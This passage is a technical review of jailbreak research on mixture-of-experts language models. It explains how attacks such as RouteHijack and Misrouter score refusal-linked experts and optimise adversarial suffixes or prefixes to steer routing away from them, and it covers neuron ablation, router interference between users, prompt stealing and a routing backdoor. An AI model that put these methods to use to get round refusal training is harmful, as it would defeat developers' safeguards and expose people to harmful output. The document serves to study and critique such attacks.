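| Hunyuan-A13B | 64 | 13.6% | 81.3% | −3.6 |
| Pangu Pro MoE | 64 | 8.7% | 70.3% | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 11.4% | 67.2% | −5.7 |

The two models with the fewest experts per layer give some support to the idea that large experts handle refusal along with other tasks. Mixtral lost almost half its experts before it reached its highest ASR, and its benchmark scores fell the most. Phi-3.5-MoE became incoherent before many attacks succeeded. On the same requests, GateBreaker reached an ASR of 55.6% on Phi-3.5-MoE, nearly twice the rate from disabling whole experts, presumably because it disables individual neurons and leaves the rest of the expert working.

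The pattern is less clear among the models with many small experts. Pangu Pro MoE needed the smallest share of experts, and te Lintelo and colleagues suggest that its grouped design separates functions better. But Qwen3-30B-A3B has twice as many experts per layer and lost more on the benchmarks than any model except Mixtral. These models come from different companies and had different safety training, so the number of experts alone can't explain the differences.

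The averages also combine large gains and losses. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 82.0% to 64.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and rose from 56.3% to 75.8% on RTE, a test of simple inference. Most of Pangu's average gain also comes from RTE. Removing experts probably didn't make these models better at reasoning, and te Lintelo and colleagues had already found that RTE scores were sensitive to how they worded the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B therefore probably lost more ability than its average drop of half a point suggests.

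How concentrated refusal appears in Mixtral also depends heavily on the measure. Te Lintelo and colleagues call it highly distributed because they had to remove so many experts, but Lai and colleagues removed only two and reduced refusals by almost 20 points. Wu and colleagues got an ASR of 56.9% when they removed the most active expert in each layer, but only 21.7% when they removed two per layer. When experts are removed, the router sends their tokens to other experts. The lower ASR could mean that these replacements happen to support refusal, or that the text was more damaged.

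### Refusal outside the routed experts

Any refusal that depends on shared experts is beyond the router's control. GateBreaker's results on four models with shared experts separate their contribution from that of the routed ones. The table gives the ASR after Wu and colleagues disabled the chosen neurons in one kind of expert or in both:

| Model | No intervention | Routed experts only | Shared experts only | Both |
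|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.1% | 13.1% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 22.0% | 48.6% | 14.1% | 53.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 10.9% | 68.4% | 39.9% | 76.9% |
| Pangu Pro MoE | 6.1% | 24.9% | 50.2% | 73.1% |

In Qwen1.5-MoE and Pangu Pro MoE, the shared experts matter more for refusal than all the targeted routed experts together, even though each layer has only four shared experts. Routing should therefore be a poor way to control refusal in these two models. In the DeepSeek model, the routed experts matter far more, and disabling neurons only in the shared experts left the ASR below its starting level. Whether routing can control refusal thus depends on the model.

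Attention's role is harder to assess. *MASCing* cites a study of dense models in which removing a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, significantly weakened safety. For mixture-of-experts models, the best evidence comes from Marbut and colleagues, who compared steering based on the whole hidden state after a layer with steering based only on the output of that layer's experts. Without a system prompt, steering based on the experts' output recovered 87% of the full effect in GPT-OSS-20B and 68% in Mixtral. With a longer safety-oriented system prompt, those figures fell to 52% and 10%. OLMoE's figure fell only from 88% to 83%, but that model refused less to begin with.

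Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts carry refusal learned in training, while attention brings in refusal that comes from the system prompt. That would explain why the experts' share falls when there is a safety prompt, but they did not isolate attention to test this. The hidden state after a layer includes what the experts in earlier layers added, so attention may not account for the whole gap. Steering can also overstate the experts' role, because an expert that contributes nothing to refusal may still output a usable refusal signal if the hidden state it received already contained one.

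*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (September 2026) notes that earlier work had not measured how much of refusal comes from experts and how much from attention and other components that process every token. This matters for text-only attacks because an adversarial suffix passes through attention as well as the router, so it could weaken refusal through attention even if every token still went to the same experts.

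## How input text changes which experts are selected

An attacker who can only add text cannot control the router directly. The router computes its scores from each token's hidden state, and added text can change the hidden states of other tokens only through attention. Later tokens do not affect a token's hidden state, so a string placed after the request leaves the routing of the request's own tokens unchanged. It can affect only the routing of what follows, including the boundary token and the answer. A string placed before the request, as in Misrouter, can also change which experts process the request itself.

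The effects of a routing change build up from layer to layer. If a different expert runs in one layer, the next layer receives a different hidden state, and its router computes different scores. This gives a short string a lot of influence but also makes the result hard to control. Fei and colleagues concede that text can only approximate a chosen routing pattern, and that a pattern far from the model's usual one may be impossible to produce.

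### Scores, probabilities and selection

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects two. Scores of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 give probabilities of about 0.35, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.12, so experts 1 and 2 run. If added text lowers expert 2's score to 0.94 and raises expert 3's to 0.96, their probabilities become 0.267 and 0.272. Each probability changes by less than two percentage points, but expert 3 now runs instead of expert 2. If the layer rescales the selected weights to sum to 1, expert 2's weight drops from 0.45 to 0 and expert 3's rises from 0 to 0.44.

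A much larger change can leave the selection the same. Suppose expert 1 starts with a score of 2.5 and the others have their original scores. Text that lowers expert 1's score to 1.2 cuts its probability from 0.66 to 0.35, but the layer still selects experts 1 and 2. Expert 1 still runs, but it has less influence because its rescaled weight falls from 0.82 to 0.55.

How easily the selection changes depends on the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. When the gap is small, a slight change in the hidden state can swap experts and make the layer's output jump. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which established the modern sparse layer, called these jumps "theoretically scary discontinuities" but reported no trouble from them in ordinary training. An attacker, however, can search for inputs that cause them. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities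 in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) is devoted to these jumps.

### Whether top-K selection defeats GCG

Xu and Belguith blame top-K selection, which is not differentiable, for disrupting GCG's gradient and making its search unstable.

Selection does not block the gradient, however. As long as no two experts are tied at the cut-off, a small enough change in the hidden state $x$ leaves the selected set $T$ alone, and the layer behaves like an ordinary smooth function. Its slope is

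$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + \sum_{i \in T} \left( g_i \frac{\partial E_i(x)}{\partial x} + E_i(x) \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x} \right)$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the hidden state that the layer passes on unchanged. Inside the sum, the first term covers changes in the selected experts' outputs, and the second covers changes in the weights given to those outputs. These weights depend on the router's scores, so some of the gradient also passes through the router. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes this as the purpose of weighting each expert's output by its probability, because the probability has a useful derivative and the choice of experts does not.

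The sum has no term for the experts outside $T$ because the layer never ran them, so the gradient contains no information about what they would have contributed. In models that rescale the weights using the formula in *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025), the unselected experts' scores also drop out of the calculation. In models that use the original probabilities as weights, those scores remain in the softmax denominator. The gradient then includes the fact that a higher score for expert 3 would shrink the weights of experts 1 and 2, but not what expert 3 would add if it ran.

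The gradient can miss a large change in the loss, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that in the first example, with rescaled weights, the loss is a weighted average of one number per expert: 2 for experts 1 and 2, and 0 for expert 3. While experts 1 and 2 are running, the loss is 2 however the weight is divided between them, so its slope with respect to every score is zero. But if a new token causes the swap described above, the loss becomes 0.56 × 2 + 0.44 × 0 = 1.12, a drop of 0.88 where the gradient predicted no change.

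People who train these models have dealt with the same gap for years. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) says that typical training leaves out the gradient of the routing choice to save computation, and *GRIN* (2024) says that the usual practice treats the gradient of the weights as a proxy for it. One remedy is DenseMixer. According to *ProbMoE* (2026), it adds up the contributions of all the experts when it computes the router's gradient, which requires the outputs of experts that the layer would otherwise skip. Xu and Belguith are therefore describing a real defect, but conventional training has produced useful routers despite it, so an incomplete gradient can still be useful.

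The defect also affects only GCG's shortlist, since the forward pass on a candidate would return the correct loss of 1.12 in the invented case. The gradient does not count the benefit of bringing in expert 3, so GCG will test a token that does this only if the token looks promising for another reason. Top-K selection should therefore make GCG's search less efficient without making it fail outright. Fei and colleagues similarly point out that with the selection fixed, the model acts as a fixed subnetwork that GCG can attack like any other. They attribute the difficulty to the selection changing during the search. GCG does compute a new gradient at every step, so each gradient at least reflects the experts running at that point.

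The results in *RouteHijack* itself are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim. GCG reached an ASR of 78.6% on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, compared with 19.8% for the requests without a suffix, even though that model selects 6 of 64 routed experts for each token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, GCG's ASR was zero. Both models use top-K selection, so something else must explain most of the difference between them. GCG can also fail on models without a router, as Meade and colleagues found with the dense 13B version of Llama 2.

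Xu and Belguith also say that GCG's fixed opening creates conflicting gradients. The later refusals they describe would affect a dense model just as much. Isolating the effect of top-K selection would require running GCG on a sparse model and a dense one with the same data and safety training. Neither routing preprint includes such a pair.

### The distribution before selection

Routing-level attacks get around the missing terms by changing what they differentiate. Their routing objectives use the routing distribution, which exists before the layer drops any experts, and its slopes are simple:

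$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1 - p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = -p_i \, p_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

Every expert's probability has a slope, whether or not the layer selected that expert, and computing the slope doesn't require running the expert. In the first example, expert 3's probability has a slope of 0.19 with respect to its own score and −0.07 with respect to expert 2's. Raising expert 3's score by 0.06 and lowering expert 2's by the same amount should increase expert 3's probability by about 0.016, which matches the actual change. A search can therefore make steady progress towards a swap before it happens, even when GCG's gradient may be flat.

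The drawback is that a probability is only a stand-in for selection. Suppose experts 1 and 2 are both refusal-associated and, for simplicity, the objective is to make the sum of their probabilities small. The layer starts with scores of 2.5, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the search compares two changes:

| Change | Sum of probabilities of experts 1 and 2 | Experts selected | Their combined weight, rescaled | Their combined weight, not rescaled |
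|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| First score falls to 1.2 | 0.63 | 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Second score falls to 0.94, third rises to 0.96 | 0.80 | 1 and 3 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Lowering the first score improves the objective about 20 times as much as the other change, so the search will select it, but only the other change removes a refusal-associated expert. The same fall in the objective can also affect the layer's output differently in different models. If a model rescales its weights, experts 1 and 2 still produce all of the layer's routed output after the first score is lowered. If it doesn't, lowering that score weakens their output about as much as removing expert 2 would.

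A search that optimizes router probabilities could lower its objective for many steps without changing which experts the layer uses. Running the model on each candidate suffix doesn't fix this, because it gives the exact router probabilities but the objective still doesn't measure which experts are selected. GCG doesn't have this problem because its loss is computed from the model's output, which reflects any change in the selected experts.

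In a grouped model such as Pangu Pro MoE, an expert could also have a higher probability than most of the selected experts and still not run, because another expert in its group has a higher probability.

The substitute is also smooth only at the router where the attacker measures it. The hidden state that reaches the router in layer 20 has already passed through the experts selected in earlier layers. The gradient from that router back to the input text therefore passes through those selections and is missing the same terms as GCG's gradient. Xu and Belguith say their method bypasses top-K selection, but differentiating the probabilities before selection bypasses it only at the measured router. GCG's gradient passes back through every layer, so a routing objective should still have an advantage in early layers, where the gradient passes through few selections. That advantage shrinks for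 deeper routers.

### Whether the router gives a better signal

Fei and colleagues describe routing as a simpler, lower-dimensional decision than generating output, mainly to explain why their attack transfers between models. Routing is lower-dimensional in one sense, since Qwen3-30B-A3B computes 6,144 router scores per token and has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. But this doesn't show which objective is easier to optimise, because GCG doesn't try to control the whole output distribution. Its loss depends on the probability of one chosen token at each position in a short opening to the response, while a routing objective may add up probabilities from hundreds of experts across dozens of layers.

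Fei and colleagues provide a more direct comparison on Qwen1.5-MoE, where they ran their search with only the output objective and then with only the routing objective. The table gives the ASR and the final routing loss, where lower means closer to the intended routing:

| Search objective | ASR, AdvBench | Routing loss, AdvBench | ASR, StrongREJECT | Routing loss, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
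| Output only | 76.0% | 3.91 | 63.3% | 3.91 |
| Routing only | 36.0% | 3.52 | 21.7% | 3.60 |

The routing signal was good enough to change which experts were selected, but it was a much worse guide to harmful answers. The search with the higher routing loss had two to three times the attack success rate (ASR) of the other. Some hand-designed prompts in the same study also reached a lower routing loss than Misrouter without a higher ASR.

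Qwen1.5-MoE may be an unfavourable model for this test, because GateBreaker's results suggest that its refusals depend mainly on shared experts. A model whose refusals depend more on routed experts might give a different result. Even so, router scores may be easier to optimise than output probabilities but predict less well whether the model will answer. The argument for routing attacks tends to conflate these two properties, and the experiment separates them.

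### Earlier attacks on routers

Researchers had used text to interfere with expert routing for other purposes before anyone tried it as a jailbreak. Most of these earlier attacks depend on how a service processes many inputs together.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that one user's text can change another user's answer. Services process several requests in a batch, and some models limit how many tokens each expert can process per batch. If the attacker's tokens fill an expert's quota first, that expert does not process the victim's tokens, which go on to the next layer without its contribution. The researchers placed seven prompts ahead of the request "1+1=" and randomly changed the tokens in those prompts, keeping the changes that helped. After 60 steps, the prompts had filled one expert's quota, and the model's most likely answer had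 changed from 2 to 1.

Hayes and colleagues call this a toy demonstration. They used Mixtral, which is normally immune to the attack because it sets no quota on how many tokens an expert can take, so they added one. Before the attack, the model gave the correct answer a probability of only 25.9%. The attack worked when an expert could take up to 40% of the batch's tokens, but failed at 50%. Randomising the order of the batch also stopped it.

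A second experiment in the same work comes closer to a routing-level jailbreak because it targeted routing directly. The researchers chose one expert in Mixtral's first layer and searched for text that would keep the victim's tokens out of it. Within 28 steps, the search found text that kept out all six of the victim's tokens that had previously gone to that expert. So a random search can steer tokens to a chosen expert without using gradients. The target was easy, though, because the attackers could choose all their own tokens, needed only 20 of them to reach the expert, and never had to change the router's scores for the victim's text.

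Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used the same kind of interference to read another user's prompt. Their attack applies to expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, up to a fixed number. The attacker submits the known part of the secret prompt followed by a guess at the next token. If the guess is right, the guessed token and the real one have identical hidden states, so their scores tie. The attacker fills all but one of the expert's places, so the order of the batch decides which of the tied tokens gets the last one. The attacker then sends the batch twice, with the two prompts in opposite orders, to find out whether there was a tie.

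The attack recovered 4,833 of 4,838 secret tokens, at an average of about 100 queries each. The conditions were very favourable to the attacker, who had a copy of the model and controlled the order of the batch. Yona and colleagues used only the first two blocks of Mixtral, replaced its normal routing with expert choice and rounded the router's weights to make ties more likely. The secrets were common English words spelled out in letters. Neither this attack nor the previous one works on a model where each token's experts depend only on its own scores, with no quota.

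*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the model's internals. Its prompts repeat a single token thousands of times. The copies end up with nearly identical hidden states, so each layer's router sends almost all of them to the same few experts. Large services often spread the experts over several processors, and the processors with little to do have to wait for the overloaded one. On eight processors, when every prompt in the batch was an attack, the time until the first token of the answer rose by 20% to 148%, depending on the model. The largest rise was with Mixtral-8x7B, and it fell to 61% when half the prompts were ordinary.

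On a commercial service running Mixtral-8x7B, the average wait was 25.8 seconds for attack prompts and 5.3 seconds for normal ones, a ratio of 4.9 with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 3.063. Uneven routing may not explain the whole difference. Mixtral uses two of eight experts, so by Huang and colleagues' formula the busiest processor can have at most four times its fair share of the work. The interval does include ratios below 4, but an outside observer cannot separate the effect of routing from network delays or queues.

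RepetitionCurse is good evidence that input text can change routing drastically. Mixtral's router distributes tokens fairly evenly on ordinary text, but repetitive text concentrates tokens on two experts per layer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can't choose which two. This hardly matters for slowing down a service, but a jailbreak that targets routing has to move tokens away from particular experts while keeping a readable request in the prompt.

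### Backdoors and routers between models

In a backdoor attack, someone who controls the training teaches the model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack on routing called BadSwitch, which optimises the trigger during pretraining, finds the experts most sensitive to it and restricts top-K selection to those experts. It succeeded up to 100% of the time on three mixture-of-experts designs. Once the model is trained, anyone can set off the backdoor with text alone, but only because the attacker built the link between trigger and experts into the model. An attacker using an adversarial suffix instead has to find a weakness in a model that somebody else trained.

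Some services also use "router" to mean a separate program that sends easy questions to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive one. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, optimised adversarial suffixes that make such a program pick the expensive model more often, with the aim of running up costs. They had no access to the program's internals, so they optimised the suffixes on a group of surrogate routers that imitate it. Unlike expert routing, this kind of routing involves a single choice per query between whole models, which may all be dense.

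## How RouteHijack and Misrouter optimise against the router

RouteHijack and Misrouter both start from an open-weight model. The attacker runs the model on sample texts, records which experts the router selects, and scores each expert by its association with refusal or compliance. The attacker then searches for a string that shifts the routing distribution towards the experts associated with compliance, and adds that string to requests sent to the target model.

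### Scoring the experts

RouteHijack scores experts by comparing which ones the model uses on refusals and on harmful answers to the same requests. Xu, Belguith and colleagues took 600 such pairs of answers from a public dataset. For an answer $a$ with $|a|$ tokens, the share of tokens that go to expert $e$ in layer $l$ is

$$F_l(e \mid a) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \mathbf{1}\left[e \in T_{l,t}\right]$$

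Here $T_{l,t}$ is the set of experts that layer $l$ selects for token $t$, and the bracket counts 1 if expert $e$ is in that set and 0 if not. Dividing by the length stops long harmful answers from outweighing short refusals. The expert's association with refusal is then

$$\Delta(l,e) = F_l(e \mid a_{\text{refuse}}) - F_l(e \mid a_{\text{comply}})$$

To find experts to suppress, Xu and colleagues apply the penalty for general-purpose experts described earlier. If $P_l(e)$ is the share of tokens in harmless text that go to the expert, its score is

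$$S(l,e) = \Delta(l,e) - P_l(e)^2$$

They rank the experts from all layers together and take those with the highest $S$ as the refusal-associated targets. For the compliance-associated targets, they take the experts with the lowest $\Delta$ and apply no penalty, because an expert that also handles ordinary language should help keep the harmful answer fluent.

Because the model doesn't write these answers itself, the experts that the counts link to processing a refusal may differ from those that lead the model to refuse. The associations are also weak for most experts. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, Xu and colleagues found that most had a $\Delta$ near zero, while a smaller group had a $\Delta$ above 0.15 or below $-0.15$. Since each target set contains 20% of the experts, the sets probably include many with only a slight association.

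Misrouter compares three collections of text. Fei and colleagues gathered 4,500 harmful requests from four public datasets, separate from the ones they used for testing. For the second collection they attached harmful continuations to the requests and varied the wording with simple jailbreak techniques. The third consists of ordinary questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset. If $U_i(D)$ is the share of texts in collection $D$ for which the router selects expert $i$, the expert's score is

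$$\Delta U_i = \lambda_1 U_i(D_{\text{harm}}) - \lambda_2 U_i(D_{\text{comp}}) - \lambda_3 U_i(D_{\text{benign}})$$

The positive weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the importance of each collection. The search steers away from high-scoring experts and towards low-scoring ones.

Fei and colleagues compute each $U_i$ on repeated random subsets and average the results, which they say makes the estimate more stable. But an average of subset averages estimates the same number as one average over the whole collection, so this step probably adds little. Repeated sampling had an effect in *SAFEx* because Lai and colleagues kept only the experts that consistently ranked high.

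Misrouter's scores are also more sensitive to differences in wording than RouteHijack's. The harmful collection contains bare requests, while the compliance collection adds answer text and rewording. An expert that mainly processes instructions could therefore get a low score regardless of its role in compliance. Some of the continuations open with phrases like "Sure, here are instructions", similar to GCG's target openings, so the scores may partly identify experts that process words of agreement.

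RouteHijack's penalty keeps general-purpose experts off the list of experts to suppress, while Misrouter's third term rewards sending tokens to them.

### Tests of the scores

Xu and colleagues ran the same attack with labels from their answer-based scores and with labels from the more common approach, which counts experts while the model reads the prompt. The average ASR over seven models was 69.3% with answer-based labels and 30.5% with prompt-based ones. Answer-based labels gave a higher ASR on every model, with gaps from 22 points on Phi-3.5-MoE to 58 points on Qwen1.5-MoE.

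This is good evidence that answer-based labels give the search better targets. Xu and colleagues also conclude that models with many small experts enforce refusal mainly while generating the answer. The test supports this conclusion less strongly, because RouteHijack's routing terms act on the last input token, before the model has generated anything. It is also unclear how the prompt-based version chose its compliance-associated experts. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts can suggest which experts respond to harm, but gives no obvious way to find experts that support compliance, so some of the gap may come from poor promotion targets.

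Even the prompt-based version did far better than the bare requests, which had an average ASR of 7.1%. Because the attack also penalises refusal words directly, it's unclear how much of either result depends on the expert labels. Xu and colleagues don't report a run with randomly labelled experts, which would show this.

Both methods rely on how often the router selects an expert, and Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, tested an alternative. They measured how strongly the model's loss in predicting a prompt's own tokens responds to small changes in an expert's router weights:

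$$G(l,e) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{l,e,j}} \right|$$

The $w_{l,e,j}$ are the $d$ entries of the vector that the router uses to score the expert, and $L$ is the prediction loss. They ranked experts by how much larger this sensitivity was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They then disabled the top-ranked experts and counted refusals on 100 new harmful requests.

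Siddiky and colleagues suppressed equal numbers of experts chosen by either a sensitivity ranking or a frequency ranking. Suppressing those chosen by sensitivity reduced refusals more in 24 of 25 comparisons. In OLMoE, suppressing 21 experts chosen by sensitivity reduced refusals from 34 to 9, while suppressing those chosen by frequency increased refusals at every setting. The largest reductions in the other four models were much smaller, at 13% to 28%. The 25 comparisons cover five overlapping sets of experts on each of five models, so they are weaker evidence than 25 independent tests would be.

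Siddiky and colleagues' result suggests that how often an expert is selected is a poor guide to its influence. This matters particularly for Misrouter, because part of its score comes from bare requests. The result doesn't show that sensitivity would beat answer-based frequency, because they built their frequency ranking from prompts, and prompt-based labels had already done worse in RouteHijack's own comparison.

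The experts with high sensitivity were also deeper in the network, on average 68% of the way through the layers, compared with 51% for an equal number of experts chosen by frequency. Deeper experts may be harder to target with a text-only attack, because the gradient has to pass back through more top-K selections before it reaches the input.

Fei and colleagues tested Misrouter's scores by switching experts off directly, with no adversarial text. They masked the experts that each version of the score marked for avoidance in Qwen1.5-MoE:

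| Collections used in the score | ASR, AdvBench | Refusals, AdvBench | ASR, StrongREJECT | Refusals, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 14.0% | 92.0% | 31.7% | 76.7% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary questions | 26.0% | 64.0% | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| All three | 62.0% | 12.0% | 76.7% | 13.3% |

Avoiding the experts that are most active on harmful requests does little by itself. Fei and colleagues say that the ordinary questions help the attack keep experts needed for coherent answers, and that the compliance collection promotes experts that tend to continue. But masking can only remove experts, so here the compliance collection must help by changing which ones the attack removes. The test doesn't include a score for harmful requests and the compliance collection without the ordinary questions, so it is unclear how much of the final gain depends on those questions.

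The AdvBench figures in the first row add up to 106%, so at least 6% of the answers counted as both refusals and successful attacks. The overlap on StrongREJECT is at least 8%. These overlaps are small compared with the improvement from the first row to the last, but they make the 14.0% hard to interpret.

In the last row, masking whole routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE has a much larger effect on refusals than disabling neurons inside them. This suggests that routing has more control over refusals than GateBreaker's results indicated, and te Lintelo and colleagues' result on the same model supports this. Removing an expert sends its tokens to other experts, which can disrupt refusal even when the shared experts keep running.

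Steering the router through text gives an attacker much weaker control than masking experts. On this model, the routing-only search described earlier reached an ASR of 36.0% on AdvBench and 21.7% on StrongREJECT, compared with 62.0% and 76.7% for masking. The gap is only a rough measure of what the attacker loses by using text, because the text objective also promotes experts and is spread across all of them.

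### What the protection of general-purpose experts achieves

To test RouteHijack's filter, Xu and colleagues added the adversarial suffix to ordinary benchmark questions. They compared a suffix optimised with the filter to one optimised without it. The table gives average accuracy over seven models:

| Benchmark | No suffix | Suffix, with filter | Suffix, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 71.0% | 68.6% | 41.6% |
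| RTE (simple inference) | 86.0% | 84.1% | 75.9% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 68.0% | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 69.4% | 67.7% | 62.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 71.5% | 71.3% | 69.6% |
| Average | 73.2% | 71.9% | 62.3% |

The average drop is 1.3 points with the filter and about 11 without it. An attacker has no reason to add the suffix to ordinary questions, so these figures are mainly useful for judging whether the model can still write a coherent answer.

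Much of the drop without the filter comes from CoLA, where the model decides whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the attack affected experts needed for grammar. A simpler possibility is that the models treated the jumbled suffix as part of the sentence and correctly rejected the combined text. Roughly 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a model that rejected every sentence would score about 30%, and both Phi-3.5-MoE and Hunyuan-A13B fell to 31.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average drop is 1.0 point with the filter and 6.2 without it, so the filter still appears to help.

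How much the filter weakens the attack is unknown, because Xu and colleagues report only benchmark scores for the unfiltered version. An expert active on ordinary text may also be important for refusal, and leaving it alone could make some attacks fail.

Fei and colleagues tested how much six models depend on general-purpose experts by masking the 10% of experts that each model used most on ordinary questions. Average accuracy on the same five benchmarks fell from 60.3% to 40.3%. The four models without shared experts lost between 22 and 32 points on average, while the two with shared experts lost less, about 11 for DeepSeek-MoE-16B and about 4 for Qwen1.5-MoE. This fits the purpose of shared experts, which is to hold common knowledge. Without a comparison that masks a random 10% of experts, it is hard to say how much of the loss comes from which experts were masked.

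The direct-masking test used only Qwen1.5-MoE, the model that depends least on general-purpose experts. Protecting those experts still raised the ASR on AdvBench by 12 points, so the benefit might be larger in a model without shared experts.

### The objectives

RouteHijack's objective has three terms. Write $p_{l,e}$ for the probability of expert $e$ in layer $l$ at the boundary token, before top-K selection. If $R_l$ is the set of refusal-associated targets in layer $l$, and $n_R$ is the number of layers that contain any, the suppression term is

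$$L_{\text{suppress}} = \frac{1}{n_R} \sum_{l} \sum_{e \in R_l} p_{l,e}$$

It falls as the router gives less probability to the targets. That probability could go to experts associated with neither refusal nor compliance, so a second term promotes the compliance-associated targets $C_l$ in the $n_C$ layers that contain them:

$$L_{\text{promote}} = \frac{1}{n_C} \sum_{l:\, C_l \neq \emptyset} \max\left(0,\; m - \sum_{e \in C_l} p_{l,e}\right)$$

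The promotion term for a layer is zero once the target experts in that layer have a combined probability of at least the threshold $m$, so the search gains nothing from raising that probability further. Xu and colleagues added this limit because pushing too much probability onto a few compliance-associated experts made the model produce gibberish.

The third term concerns output words. It looks at the first $W$ tokens of the answer and penalises any probability given to a set $V$ of tokens taken from refusal phrases:

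$$L_{\text{refusal}} = -\frac{1}{W} \sum_{t=1}^{W} \log\left(1 - \sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid q, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $s$ is the suffix, and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the answer tokens generated so far. A position where refusal tokens have a combined probability of 0.9 contributes 2.30 before averaging, compared with 0.11 when that probability is 0.1.

Unlike GCG, which rewards one particular opening, this term accepts any opening that avoids the listed tokens. The model can therefore start its answer in a way that suits the request, but gibberish also satisfies the term. Xu and colleagues also split the phrases into separate tokens, so common words such as "I" count against a suffix even when they begin a helpful answer.

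The full objective is a weighted sum, with positive weights $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$:

$$L = c_1 L_{\text{suppress}} + c_2 L_{\text{promote}} + c_3 L_{\text{refusal}}$$

Misrouter's routing objective is simpler. It multiplies each expert's probability by its score and adds up the results:

$$L_{\text{route}} = \sum_{i} \Delta U_i \, p_i$$

The sum includes every expert, even those with scores near zero. Fei and colleagues chose this over a fixed list of experts to avoid because it may be impossible to find text that keeps tokens away from the experts on a particular list. Summing over all experts lets the search change the routing wherever it is easiest to change.

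Misrouter uses this objective alone in the first phase of the search. In the second phase it adds $L_{\text{out}}$, which is GCG's loss for a target harmful opening:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{out}} + \beta L_{\text{route}}$$

The positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two terms, which can conflict because a token that makes the opening more likely may also undo the routing change. The first phase searches for a favourable routing pattern, which gives the second phase a better starting point. Keeping the routing term in the second phase makes the search less likely to leave that pattern.

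A hypothetical layer with four experts shows how the routing objectives differ. Expert R is associated with refusal, C is associated with compliance, G is general-purpose and O is neutral. Suppose Misrouter gives R a score of 0.4, C −0.3, G −0.2 and O 0. Suppose also that RouteHijack suppresses only R and promotes only C, with a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 1 on each of its two routing terms.

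| Routing probabilities (R, C, G, O) | RouteHijack's two routing terms | Misrouter's routing objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 (start) | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

Moving probability from R to G improves both objectives, although RouteHijack's objective does not reward the gain in G itself. Moving it to C instead improves both objectives more. The last two rows show the effect of the threshold. They score the same under RouteHijack, but Misrouter's objective scores the last row better, where the general-purpose expert has almost no probability left.

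Misrouter's objective has no such limit. In any layer, it is lowest when the router gives all the probability to the single expert with the lowest score, which is the kind of concentration that Xu and colleagues found harmful to fluency. In practice, changing the text may not shift the router that far. The term for ordinary questions also helps preserve fluency, because it lowers the scores of experts that can write coherent text.

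### Where each method measures routing

RouteHijack measures the router at the boundary token because the model computes the first token of its answer there, but it chooses which experts to target using the tokens of complete answers. An expert that is very active in the middle of a refusal may rarely run at the boundary token, so suppressing it there would achieve little. The method therefore depends on the routing change at the boundary token lasting into the answer, or on the first words of the answer shifting later routing in the same direction.

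Xu and colleagues describe the boundary token both as the last token of the request with its suffix and as the last token before the answer. In most chat models these are different tokens, because a few marker tokens separate the user's text from the reply. The attacker has more control if the measured token belongs to the suffix, because the search can change its routing by replacing it. A marker token is fixed, so the suffix can influence its routing only through attention.

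Misrouter's string comes before the request and can change the routing of every token after it. Fei and colleagues describe the probability $p_i$ as aggregated over "the relevant layers and token positions", but don't specify the positions. If they include the added string's own tokens, the search could lower its objective by choosing tokens that go to favourable experts, even if the request's tokens still go to the same experts. A low routing loss would then overstate how much the attack changed the way the model processes the request.

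### What the search keeps from GCG

RouteHijack and Misrouter both use GCG's search with a different loss. Like GCG, RouteHijack repeatedly uses gradients to shortlist token substitutions, then tests them by computing the actual loss. Fei and colleagues say their implementation builds on GCG-style optimisation.

Xu and colleagues also discard any candidate suffix whose length in tokens changes when it is converted to text and tokenised again. An attacker can only send text, and the target model may split that text into different tokens from those used in the search. For example, if the search picks "under" followed by "stand", the model may read a single token, "understand". The suffix is then one token shorter, and the router values that the attacker measured no longer apply.

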